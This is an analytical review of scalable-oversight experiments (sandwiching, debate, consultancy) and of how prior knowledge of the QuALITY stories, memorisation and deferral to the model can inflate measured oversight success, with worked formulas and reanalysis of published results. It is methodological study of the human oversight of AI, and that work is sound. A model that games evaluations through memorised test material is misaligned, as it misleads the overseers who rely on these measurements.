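# Prior knowledge of raters and models as a hidden confound in human evaluation

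## What an oversight experiment is meant to measure

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better than its supervisors at the task. This is a practical problem because training language models relies heavily on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns from those judgments to predict what people will approve of, and its predictions become the reward for training the first model. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people cannot tell true answers from false ones, this procedure trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

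*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. They cannot perform others but can recognize a good result, as when a simulated robot does a backflip. In a third kind of task, an answer's flaws are too subtle for an unaided person to notice. The paper's example is Go, where only a player about as strong as the program AlphaZero can tell whether a move it proposes is good. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure meant to help in such cases by giving a weaker rater (the person who scores or chooses between answers) a structured way to judge a stronger system.

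Nobody can check a rater's verdict on a question that is beyond everyone, so researchers test oversight protocols on questions whose answers are already known and arrange for the rater not to know them. The experiment measures oversight only to the extent that the rater really doesn't know the answers. But the answer key and the source (the story, article or book that the question is about) are often both on the public internet, where a rater may have seen them years ago and where developers collect training data.

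### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed one way to run such an experiment, called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which the model is more able than one group of people and less able than another, then looks for a procedure that lets the less able group reproduce the more able group's judgments. For example, people who cannot program might try to bring a coding model up to the standard that software engineers could train it to, or people who barely know French might try the same with a model that translates into French. The motivating case was medical advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, seemed to contain enough information about symptoms and remedies to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote like a random internet user.

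*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experiment with three parties. Expert evaluators have all the skill or knowledge needed to check the work. The model has most of it but does not reliably apply it. The non-expert participants understand the task and mean well but lack some crucial skill or knowledge. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the participants did.

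Bowman and colleagues left experts out of their own trial and used multiple-choice questions with an existing answer key, which made the experiment much simpler but somewhat less realistic. Participants talked to an unreliable AI assistant in a chat window before answering, and they did better than either the assistant or unaided participants. This result is evidence about oversight by non-experts only if the participants really lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves. Forbidding web searches doesn't ensure this, because participants can still use what they remember.

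### Debate, consultancy and the hidden passage

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a protocol in which two equally able AI systems defend answers to a question in short alternating statements. A judge (the usual name for the rater in these experiments) then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's win is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to settle the passport question, rather than compare every possible destination. Debate depends on the proposal's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question, which is why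 people run debate experiments.

Consultancy is the usual comparison condition. A single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the consultant before choosing. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one non-expert faces one expert who may be misleading them, with no opponent to point out what the expert has left out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. A judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time, so any accuracy above that has to come from the questioning, the evidence, or something the judge already knew.

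An experiment of either kind needs advisers who know more than the judge. Michael and colleagues created this gap by letting the debaters read a story that the judge could not see, an arrangement called here the hidden-passage design (they call it "information-asymmetric debates"). In most of their sessions the debaters were people, many of them from a university debate team, standing in for more capable future AI. The judge saw the question, two candidate answers, the arguments, and short quotations from the story, which the software highlighted so the judge could trust that they were verbatim. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, including at most 250 of quotation. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so a full round could reveal up to 1.8% of the text. The researchers chose fiction because general knowledge is little help with what a character in an invented story did or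 felt, so a judge who has never read the story has to depend on the debaters.

An oversight experiment can rely on a difference in ability without hiding anything from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited non-experts to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). A strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the debating. Judges in this design vary in how much they already know, and some will hold a correct belief from the start. Carro and colleagues therefore asked for an answer both before and after the debate. They argue that without the earlier answer, nobody could separate the effect of the debate from knowledge the judge already had.

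### The QuALITY stories

Several of the best-known oversight experiments, including those of Bowman and colleagues and Michael and colleagues, take their questions from one dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on 381 English texts. Of these, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly public-domain books. Most of the stories are science fiction, and most date from the 1950s to the 1970s. The other texts are articles from the magazine *Slate* and other nonfiction. The texts range from roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and average about 5,000 tokens, a count that includes punctuation marks. Bowman and colleagues loosely describe the stories as about 5,000 words long.

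The dataset appeals to oversight researchers because of how Pang and colleagues built it. Writers read a whole text before composing questions about it. One group of annotators then answered with no time limit, while five others had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to choose an answer. If most of the hurried group got a question wrong and the unhurried readers agreed on the answer, the question went into QuALITY-HARD, a subset with about half of the questions. On a sample of the full set, the majority answer of new readers with unlimited time was correct 93.5% of the time. So the right answer is fairly clear to anyone who has read the story, but for about half of the questions a quick search will usually not find it. Bowman and colleagues therefore gave their participants five minutes with the text, too little to read it through. Michael and colleagues hid the text altogether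 and used only Gutenberg stories from the hard subset.

Pang and colleagues also objected that the whole books and film scripts used in an earlier dataset, NarrativeQA, are usually famous, so the training data of large models contains plenty of analysis and discussion of them. Less has been written about a forgotten magazine story. But obscurity does more to rule out prior knowledge in human readers than in models, because a developer who trains on an entire free library includes the obscure stories along with the classics.

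A good score without the text also doesn't prove that anyone remembers it. When Pang and colleagues gave models only the question and the four options, the best model scored 43.3%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Hints in the wording of the options could produce such a score even if the model knew nothing about the story.

For *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) hired people to write and review summaries of 100 science fiction stories, many of them from QuALITY. The main worry with summaries is faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports every claim in the summary. A rater can verify this only after reading the whole story, which took the writers 20 to 40 minutes. Because reading takes so long, it is tempting to use raters who have already read the story, or models that can process it in seconds.

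### Prior knowledge as a confound

A confound is a factor outside the question under study that affects the result in a way the experimenter cannot separate from the effect of interest. Suppose a school tests a new tutor by giving the tutor's pupils an exam, and some of them have already seen the questions. Those pupils get high marks, partly from memory and perhaps partly because of the tutor, but the school cannot tell from the marks alone how much each contributed. If every pupil in the school had seen the questions, even an excellent tutor might look useless, because the pupils without a tutor would do just as well.

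Prior knowledge is whatever a rater or model knew about the source or the answer before the experiment began. It can distort the results of an oversight experiment, as a leaked exam distorts test scores. Three parties can bring prior knowledge into the experiment.

A human rater who has already read the story or knows the subject can choose the right answer while ignoring the debate, and that answer is then counted as a success for the protocol. A model judge, a language model that researchers use in place of a human rater because it is cheap and fast, may draw on memorized text that the design was supposed to withhold from it. If the model under evaluation has memorized the source, it can produce a good answer or summary without working it out from the text it was given, which makes its overseers look more successful than they would be with unfamiliar material.

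Whether prior knowledge of a text harms an experiment depends on who has it. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4's training data probably contained the Gutenberg stories they used. This did not concern them when GPT-4 was a debater, because debaters are supposed to know the text and were given it anyway. But they warned that it could spoil later experiments with AI judges, because it would be hard to guarantee that the judge was relying on the debate and not on the story.

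Researchers also cannot assume that a model judge knows as little as the person it replaces. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, commercial models picked the true statement 85% to 93% of the time before any debate. Human judges, balanced by design so that roughly half started from a false general belief, picked it about 41% of the time. The questions were about real science, so the models' lead reflects broad knowledge more than memory of any one text, but it still leaves much less room for a debate to improve their accuracy.

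### Contamination and memorization

For models, contamination and memorization are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Contamination is the presence of test material, or its source, in a model's training data. Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce or use specific training text without being given it.

Contamination can be more or less damaging. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* that training data often include either the test sets themselves or the original texts the tests were made from. Both are possible with QuALITY. The stories are on Project Gutenberg, and Pang and colleagues withheld the answers only for the test portion of the dataset. Bowman and colleagues took their questions from the validation portion, and Michael and colleagues took theirs from the training and development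 portions, so a model trained on later copies of the web could have seen the answers as well as the stories.

A contaminated model has not necessarily memorized anything. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it could reproduce nearly the whole book. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this kind of exact recall verbatim memorization. More than verbatim memorization matters for oversight, because a model that cannot recite a single page of a story may still know how it ends.

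Memorization does not always raise a score. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) distinguish memorization from exploitation, which is the gain in task performance that a model gets from test examples it saw in training. In controlled trials with small models, they found clear memorization with almost no exploitation in some cases, and in others a larger gain in score than their test of explicit recall suggested. Evidence that a story was in the training data is therefore a reason to suspect the score, but it does not show how large the error is. A model's failure to recite the story also does not prove that its score is unaffected.

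Wei and colleagues treat a test score as part true performance and part contamination. When a model gets an item right, they ask whether it had memorized the answer, and what it would have answered if it hadn't. Nobody can directly observe that second answer in a model that has already seen the item, or in a human judge who has already read the story. An oversight experiment needs that answer from both the rater and the model to measure how much of a measured success would remain if nobody had known the source.

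## How prior knowledge enters a measured score

Suppose a rater answers 100 multiple-choice questions under an oversight protocol and gets 80 right. How much credit the protocol deserves depends on how many of the answers the rater already knew, and can be roughly estimated with simple arithmetic. The formulas here are illustrative and don't describe how people really judge, since they assume that the rater either knows the answer, and gets it right whatever anyone argues, or knows nothing about the question.

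Let k be the share of questions the rater knows, and u the accuracy the protocol produces on the rest. The observed accuracy A is then

A = k + (1 − k)u

The experimenter wants u but sees only A. The score overstates the protocol by

A − u = k(1 − u)

and anyone who knows k can recover the corrected figure:

u = (A − k)/(1 − k)

If the rater who answered 80 of 100 questions correctly already knew 40 of the answers, the other 40 correct answers came from the 60 questions the rater didn't know. The protocol's accuracy on those questions is 67%, so the raw score of 80% overstates it by 13 points.

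Prior knowledge raises the scores of weak protocols the most. If raters already know 40% of the answers (k = 0.4), a protocol that is right half the time on unknown questions scores 70%, while one that is right 95% of the time scores 97%. The error rate is 1 − A = (1 − k)(1 − u), so prior knowledge removes 40% of the errors under either protocol, and the weak protocol gains more because it has more errors to remove.

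Exam statisticians call advance knowledge of leaked questions item preknowledge. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes a method by McLeod that starts from a standard statistical model of test-taking. In that model, a person has some probability of guessing each question correctly, whatever their ability, and McLeod increases this probability to include preknowledge. The formula for A has the same form, with k in place of the guessing term. On a 28-question test with 15 leaked questions, McLeod's method caught 80% of cheats and cleared 97% of honest candidates. Such methods compare a person's answers to old questions, which may have leaked, with their answers to new ones, which can't have. An oversight experiment that uses only old stories doesn't allow this comparison.

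The usual way to estimate k is from the naive baseline, the accuracy of a judge who sees only the question and the answer options. Call this accuracy N, and let g be the chance that a blind guess is right, which is 1/2 with two options and 1/4 with four. If the judge knows some answers and guesses the others, then N = k + (1 − k)g, so

k = (N − g)/(1 − g)

A naive score of 55% on four-option questions therefore implies that the judge knows 40% of the answers. For true-false questions, the formula reduces to the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, traces this exam-scoring rule to 1920.

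### Deferring to the model

In sandwiching experiments, raters can also consult an AI assistant, and their prior knowledge can then raise the pair's score above either member's. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe how raters can achieve this without being able to evaluate what the assistant writes, by answering alone when they know the answer and copying the assistant when they don't. The paper suggests that this strategy explains some of the success of Bowman and colleagues' participants, who outscored both the assistant and unaided people.

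Let m be the share of questions the model gets right, and assume for the moment that this has nothing to do with which questions the rater knows. The team gets the known questions right, plus a share m of the others:

team score = k + (1 − k)m

When a rater answers the fraction k of questions they already know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, the team beats a model with accuracy m by k(1 − m). On a test of 100 four-option questions, a rater who knows 40 of the answers and guesses at the other 60 would get about 15 of those right, scoring 55% alone. A model with 60% accuracy would get 36 of the same 60 right, so the team would score 76%. That is 16 points more than the model alone, even though the rater never checked the model's answers. An experimenter who saw only the three scores could easily mistake this for successful oversight.

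The advantage shrinks as models improve. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same rater brings the team to 97%, a gain of 2 points. This matters because the researchers are mainly interested in models that are better than their overseers at nearly everything. A gain from deferral is weak evidence of how people would do with such a model, because the person would know the answer to hardly any questions that the model gets wrong.

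Deferral works this well only if raters can tell which answers they know and keep those answers when the model disagrees. People using a model can also score lower than the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues picked questions that few participants would know, people using the model scored 71% and the model alone scored 75%.

### Why totals are not enough

The team formula's least safe assumption is that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the gaps in the rater's knowledge. Under the deferral strategy, the rater improves on the model only on questions where the rater knows the answer and the model is wrong, and the totals do not show how many of these there are. In each row of this table, the rater knows 40 answers out of 100 and the model gets 60 right, so the rater alone scores about 55% and the model 60%.

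| What the rater knows | Known, model right | Known, model wrong | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only questions the model gets right | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| A random 40 questions | 24 | 16 | 76% |
| Exactly the questions the model gets wrong | 0 | 40 | 100% |

A team score of 76% is therefore ambiguous. If the rater knows only what the model also gets right, deferral produces 60%, and the other 16 points must have another source, perhaps real oversight. If the rater knows exactly what the model gets wrong, a team at 76% has done much worse than deferral would have. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter needs to record, for every question, whether the rater could answer it alone and whether the model got it right.

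In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected records of this kind for 3,957 questions from eight datasets. They took the most common answer of three unassisted people as the human answer. People were right on 62.5% of questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, which Shi and colleagues call the opportunity. Someone who always picked the right answer when either side had it would have scored 78.0%. If the two sides' errors had been independent, the opportunity would have been about 22% and this best possible score about 87%. But people and Sonnet tended to fail on the same questions. People got about 76% right where Sonnet was right, but only 37% where it was wrong.

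So a calculation that assumes independence will probably exaggerate what deferral can achieve, at least on tasks like these. The 78.0% figure is also a ceiling, because the team isn't told which answer to believe. Shi and colleagues tried rules that chose between the human and model answers, mostly based on how confident each was. Even when they picked the best rule for each of 260 setups after seeing the results, the combination averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet before choosing, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't establish cause, but it does suggest that people who could have answered correctly alone sometimes defer to the model. In that case, a k measured without assistance is too high for the assisted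 condition.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) had found smaller gains from AI assistance in a task where the AI's errors correlated more strongly with people's. The paper suggested showing the AI's prediction only after the person has given an initial answer, to keep the two judgments independent.

### Comparing two protocols

Researchers often care less about a protocol's score than about whether it beats another protocol. Prior knowledge raises both scores and brings them closer together. If two protocols have accuracies u₁ and u₂ on unknown questions and the raters know the same share k in both conditions, the difference an experimenter observes is

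A₁ − A₂ = (1 − k)(u₁ − u₂)

Suppose raters who don't already know the answer to a question get it right 80% of the time with debate and 70% with consultancy. If raters already know 40% of the answers, measured accuracy will be 88% with debate and 82% with consultancy. Both protocols look better than they are, and debate's advantage falls from 10 points to 6.

A smaller difference takes more data to detect. The number of judgments needed grows in proportion to

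[A₁(1 − A₁) + A₂(1 − A₂)] / (A₁ − A₂)²

where the top line measures the random variation in the two scores. With unknown questions only, an experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about 290 judgments for each protocol. With the mixed set the number is about 550, or 1.9 times as many. An experimenter who could identify the known questions and discard them would need about 480, because 60% of 480 leaves roughly the required 290. So most of the extra cost comes from asking questions that carry no information about the protocol, and the rest from leaving them in the analysis.

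An experiment with a fixed budget may therefore find no significant difference between two protocols that differ substantially, because the raters already knew too many of the answers. Comparing error rates as a ratio helps. In the example, there are two errors under debate for every three under consultancy, both in the raw scores (12% and 18%) and on the unknown questions (20% and 30%).

All of this holds only if k is the same in both conditions. If the raters in one condition know 40% of the answers and those in the other know 20%, two protocols with the same 70% accuracy on unknown questions will score 82% and 76%. This 6-point difference looks just like the real one in the example above. Random assignment evens out knowledge on average, but with only a couple of dozen raters, the groups can easily differ.

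### A baseline at chance does not prove ignorance

So far the rater has either known an answer or had no idea. People can also be sure of something false. Let w be the share of questions on which the rater holds a confident false belief and keeps it whatever the protocol does. Then

A = k + (1 − k − w)u

and the naive baseline is N = k + (1 − k − w)g. Take questions with two options, and a rater who knows 30% of the answers and is confidently wrong about another 30%. The rater guesses at the remaining 40% and gets half of them right, so the naive score is 30 + 20 = 50%, exactly what a completely ignorant rater would get.

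With two options, equal amounts of knowledge and false belief always cancel in this way. With four options, false belief must be three times as common as knowledge to cancel it, because knowing the answer raises the chance of a correct response by 75 points, from 25% to 100%, while a false belief lowers it by 25 points, to zero. A rater who knows 20% of the answers, holds false beliefs about 60%, and guesses the rest would score 25%.

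A common check for prior knowledge, testing judges without the source text, can miss it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave model judges only the question and the possible answers, partly to see whether the dataset had contaminated their training. A score well above chance would be a reason for suspicion, but a score at chance does not rule out knowledge, because something else may be leading the judge to wrong answers. A confident false belief about an obscure story seems unlikely, but misleading hints could have the same effect. The hard subset of QuALITY consists of questions that most hurried readers got wrong, so a judge who relied on surface impressions might score below chance there, and some memory of the stories could raise the score back to chance (50%).

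Hidden beliefs of this kind can also raise or lower the protocol's own score. If the rater who knows 30% of the answers and holds false beliefs about another 30% uses a protocol that gets 80% of the remaining 40% of questions right, the score is 30 + 32 = 62%. The experimenter sees a chance-level baseline, concludes that the raters knew nothing, and underestimates the protocol by 18 points.

Carro and colleagues deliberately created an extreme case by instructing Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Before any debate, the judges' pooled accuracy on two-option questions was 52%, close to chance, but judges with the true belief were right 91% of the time and those with the false belief 13%. After the debates, pooled accuracy was 51%, and the two groups had moved further apart, to 93% and 8%. A reader who saw only the pooled scores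 would conclude that the judges had no relevant prior knowledge and that the debates had not affected them.

The firm beliefs in that case came from the experimenters' instructions, but *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes something similar in human experts. They predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and compares the outcomes. The experts were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident. A majority vote of 15 experts got 24 of 50 tests right. These experts shared so much conventional wisdom that the paper counts their 15 judgments as fewer than two independent ones.

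High agreement between raters can thus be a sign that they hold prior beliefs, even when their accuracy is at chance. Suppose every rater holds the same true beliefs about 30% of two-option questions, holds the same false beliefs about another 30%, and guesses on the rest. Their expected accuracy is 50%, but two of them will give the same answer on 80% of the questions, compared with 50% for blind guessers. Hints in the wording of the options could also produce this pattern.

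A baseline away from chance is also ambiguous. With two options, k − w = 2N − 1, so the baseline N gives only the difference between the share of answers judges know (k) and the share they are confidently wrong about (w). Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 to judge true-or-false claims about it. In the debate sessions, 63% of the initial answers were correct, and the two groups were about 2 points apart. Knowledge therefore exceeded false belief by about 26 points. That would fit judges who knew 26% of the answers and had no false beliefs, but also judges who knew 60% and were confidently wrong about 34%.

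Random variation can also move a baseline. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' main debate condition started at 41%, while the groups in the four other conditions, drawn from the same pool, all started between 50% and 52%. The low start could mean that the debate judges had more false beliefs than knowledge, or it could be partly bad luck. If it was partly bad luck, some of their rise to 58% would have happened even without the debate, because people who guess badly once will on average do better the next time.

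### Performance gap recovered

A raw score of 88% means little without knowing what the raters would have scored with no help, and what they could have scored at best. The performance gap recovered combines these into one number. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it for experiments in which a weak model's answers serve as training data for a stronger one. The measure is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Khan and colleagues adapted it to judges:

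performance gap recovered = (protocol − naive) / (full access − naive)

Here "naive" is the naive baseline, and "full access" is the accuracy of a judge who can read the source. The reported figure for debate with model judges is about 60%.

Prior knowledge cancels out of the measure if raters know the same share k of the answers in all three conditions. Each difference in the formula is then 1 − k times what it would be on unknown questions alone, and this factor cancels. For example, suppose accuracy on unknown two-option questions is 50% for a naive judge, 80% under the protocol and 95% with full access. The protocol then recovers 30 of 45 points, or 67%. With k = 0.4, the three scores become 70%, 88% and 97%, and the protocol recovers 18 of 27 points, which is again 67%. False beliefs would also cancel if raters held them in all three conditions, but raters would abandon most of them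 after reading the source.

The cancellation fails if nobody measures the naive baseline, because the protocol then gets credit for what the judges already knew. An experimenter who assumes the judges would have scored 50% without help will compute 38/47, or 81%. One who divides the protocol's score by the full-access score will get 91%.

A naive baseline that is too high makes the protocol look worse. If the experimenter measures it on different people, who happen to know more and score 80%, the protocol seems to recover only 8 of 17 points, or 47%. A full-access score from different people can be wrong in the same way, and researchers sometimes use one. Khan and colleagues, for example, did not have human judges read the stories and instead used the 89% that QuALITY's annotators had achieved.

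Even with all three conditions measured properly, the result becomes unstable when raters already know a lot. At k = 0.4, the gap between naive and full access is 27 points, and a one-point error in the protocol's score moves the result by almost 4 points. At k = 0.9, the gap is 4.5 points, and the same error moves the result by 22 points.

The three scores in the formula also do not show prior knowledge in the system under supervision. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage. Their strong models had been trained on text in which people performed the same kinds of task well, which may have made it artificially easy to bring out that ability with weak supervision. A future model with superhuman knowledge would not have been trained on examples of superhuman work. A high recovered gap today may therefore depend partly on the model's training text.

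### What the arithmetic leaves out

The main simplification is the division of questions into known and unknown. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* reports that critics have objected to the same simplification in the old right-minus-wrong rule ever since it appeared, because students usually have at least partial knowledge. *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items* points out that someone who can rule out all but two options has a 50% chance of picking the right one. A rater who could do this on every four-option question would have a naive score of 50%, and the formula would put k at 33%, even though the rater knows none of the answers.

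*The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* measured partial knowledge of this sort in 25 people, using 63 general-knowledge questions. When participants failed to recall an answer, they still recognized it 33.7% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Under the formula, that score corresponds to knowing about 12% of the answers they had failed to recall.

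The formula also counts answers as known when they can be guessed from the options alone. Pang and colleagues' best model scored 43.3% without the text, which the formula converts to 24% known, even if hints in the wording account for all of that 24%. The remedy depends on the cause, because replacing the stories with new ones would rule out answers from memory but leave badly worded options as guessable as before.

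Questions people already know the answers to tend to be easier, so after the correction, u describes the protocol's accuracy on the harder questions that remain. The protocol might have done better on the full set with raters who knew none of the answers, in which case the correction is too large.

Judges can also be argued out of things they know. In the consultancy sessions that Rahman and colleagues ran, judges who started with the correct answer kept it in only 49% of the sessions where the consultant argued for a false one. Some of the answers they gave up were surely lucky guesses, but others may have been things they knew. A correction that subtracts every initially correct answer as "known" would therefore remove too much.

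Finally, a rater may know things that don't settle the question but make the arguments easier to judge. Someone who has read a lot of 1950s science fiction might notice that a debater's account of a plot makes no sense, even without having read the story. In the formulas, such a rater has k = 0 and a high u, so the benefit of this knowledge counts as an effect of the protocol. Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose of the experiment. Real overseers will have background knowledge too, and helping them use it is part of what a protocol is for. But the result won't generalize to questions on which nobody has such knowledge.

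## Participants who already know some answers

Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment was an influential early sign that people can get better answers from an unreliable model than it gives by default. Participants' prior knowledge is a serious alternative explanation for that result on at least one of the experiment's two tasks.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, hired ten people through the data-labeling startup Surge AI and assigned five to each of two tasks. One task used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions drawn largely from practice tests for high-school, college and professional exams. In one question, a deed limits the size of the lots a buyer may create, and the test-taker has to say what kind of legal covenant that is. The other task used QuALITY, and participants had five minutes for each question and its story.

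The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful in conversation. Participants could ask it anything, and a reset button cleared the conversation. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. After every answer, the software showed the correct one so participants could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Anything they learned about the material would have helped most in the later, unaided round, which would make the assistant look less useful.

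| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

In the best setting, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and based its answer on the version that a scoring model rated highest. The votes of more confident people counted for more. A person with the model beat the model's best setting by about 10 points on both tasks, and beat a person alone by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY.

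Bowman and colleagues point to the participants' questioning strategies. On MMLU, participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the model in between, to see whether it contradicted itself. Such questioning would count as real oversight, although it sometimes failed. One question asked which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The participant put two of the options to the model separately, as true-or-false statements. The model rejected the correct one, authoritarian leadership, and said that a democratic leader had run the most productive group. The participant chose "democratic".

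### Dropping the participants who knew the most

The scores in the table come from four of the five people in each group. The fifth person in each group scored far higher than the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and outscored the model in its best setting. Bowman and colleagues removed both because sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply. They could not completely rule out cheating, but their other interactions with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

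They concede that this creates a "real but unavoidable selection effect". People who already do well alone have the least to gain from an assistant, so removing them hides cases in which the assistant fails to help. The effect is probably modest here. Even if the two removed participants had gained nothing from the model, including them would reduce the average gain only from 18 points to 15 on MMLU, and from 28 to 23 on QuALITY. Including them might even have widened the assisted participants' lead over the model alone, since someone who scores 84% unaided can beat the others' assisted average of 75.4% by ignoring the assistant.

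A larger problem is that the exclusion removes whole participants, even though prior knowledge varies from question to question. The four who remained on MMLU still scored 57.2% alone, compared with 25% for guessing, so they evidently knew many of the answers. A stricter analysis would keep every participant and discard the questions each could already answer. This isn't possible with Bowman and colleagues' data, because participants never attempted the assisted questions on their own.

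### What deferral predicts on MMLU

Unaided accuracy of 57.2% on four-option questions implies that participants knew a share k of about 0.43. If they copied the model on the rest, and it was right 57.2% of the time, the deferral formula predicts

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 75.6%

The observed score was 75.4%. Neither Bowman and colleagues' paper nor the later critique of it by Recchia and colleagues includes this calculation. The close match is partly luck, because with 100 questions in each condition, chance could easily have moved the scores by several points.

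The prediction also depends on which of the model's scores goes into the formula. The model scored 57.2% when it had to pick an option without writing out any reasoning. Participants could ask it to reason step by step, and many did. If that raised its score to the 65.6% it reached in the best setting, deferral should have produced about 80%, which is higher than the participants scored.

Most important, the formula assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the gaps in people's knowledge. If participants knew only answers that the model also got right, the prediction would be 57.2%. Partial overlap is more realistic. In Shi and colleagues' records, people answered 62.5% of all questions correctly, but only 37% of those the model got wrong. If the MMLU participants' accuracy dropped in the same proportion, they would know about 12% of the answers that the model got wrong. Deferral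 would then yield about 62%, and something else, such as good questioning, would have to explain the other 13 points. The comparison is crude because the questions and models differed, but it shows that deferral could account for all of the gain over the model or for less than a third of it.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a later dataset, provides another test of the formula. In it, 650 paid online workers answered questions from a set of 396 MMLU items, both alone and with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In one condition, each person answered a question alone before discussing it with the model. The table compares assisted scores in that condition with the deferral prediction, which is not part of the paper.

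| Subject and model | People alone | Model alone | Deferral prediction | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary math, GPT-4o | 78% | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| High school math, GPT-4o | 41% | 85% | 88% | 73% |
| Conceptual physics, GPT-4o | 55% | 97% | 98% | 84% |
| Elementary math, Llama | 81% | 88% | 97% | 90% |
| High school math, Llama | 45% | 64% | 74% | 64% |
| Conceptual physics, Llama | 46% | 62% | 73% | 73% |

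People fell short of the prediction in five of the six rows. With GPT-4o, they also did worse than the model alone. Only 10% of their initially correct answers became wrong after the conversation, while 54% of their wrong answers became right. The larger problem was getting the model to give its best answer. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself but that people using GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. People often asked a related but different question, or left out information that a math problem needed.

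Deferring to a model therefore takes some skill, and Bowman and colleagues' participants reached a score that most of these later groups would have missed. They had more practice, with 100 assisted questions and feedback after each, while the later groups had nine questions and no feedback. So even if they succeeded mainly by deferring, they were probably good at asking the model questions, which is a useful skill but a different one from telling when the model is wrong.

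### What deferral means on timed QuALITY

The unaided score of 48.6% on QuALITY converts to a k of about 0.31, but probably hardly any of that is prior knowledge. Participants had five minutes with the story, so k mostly reflects what they could find by skimming and what they could infer from the wording of the options. The wording may matter more than the skimming, given how well Pang and colleagues' best model did without the text.

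The formula gives 72% from the model's direct score and 77% from its best setting. The observed score was 76.8%. The formula fits about as well here as it does on MMLU, even though prior knowledge is a poor explanation in this case. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that people were deferring.

QuALITY participants could also check the model against the source, which was impossible on MMLU. They asked the model for quotations and searched the story to see whether they were real. When it paraphrased, they searched for distinctive words it had used, such as "radium gun". This is closer to what an oversight experiment is supposed to test, although it only works when the overseer has the source.

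Pooling four people's answers by vote helps when they make different mistakes. Among people using the model, pooling raised accuracy by 9 points on QuALITY but by less than 3 on MMLU, even though it raised accuracy by 9 points for unaided people on MMLU. The aided gain on MMLU may have been small because participants copied the same wrong answers from the model, or because the questions they still got wrong were too hard for everyone.

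### Short conversations and right answers

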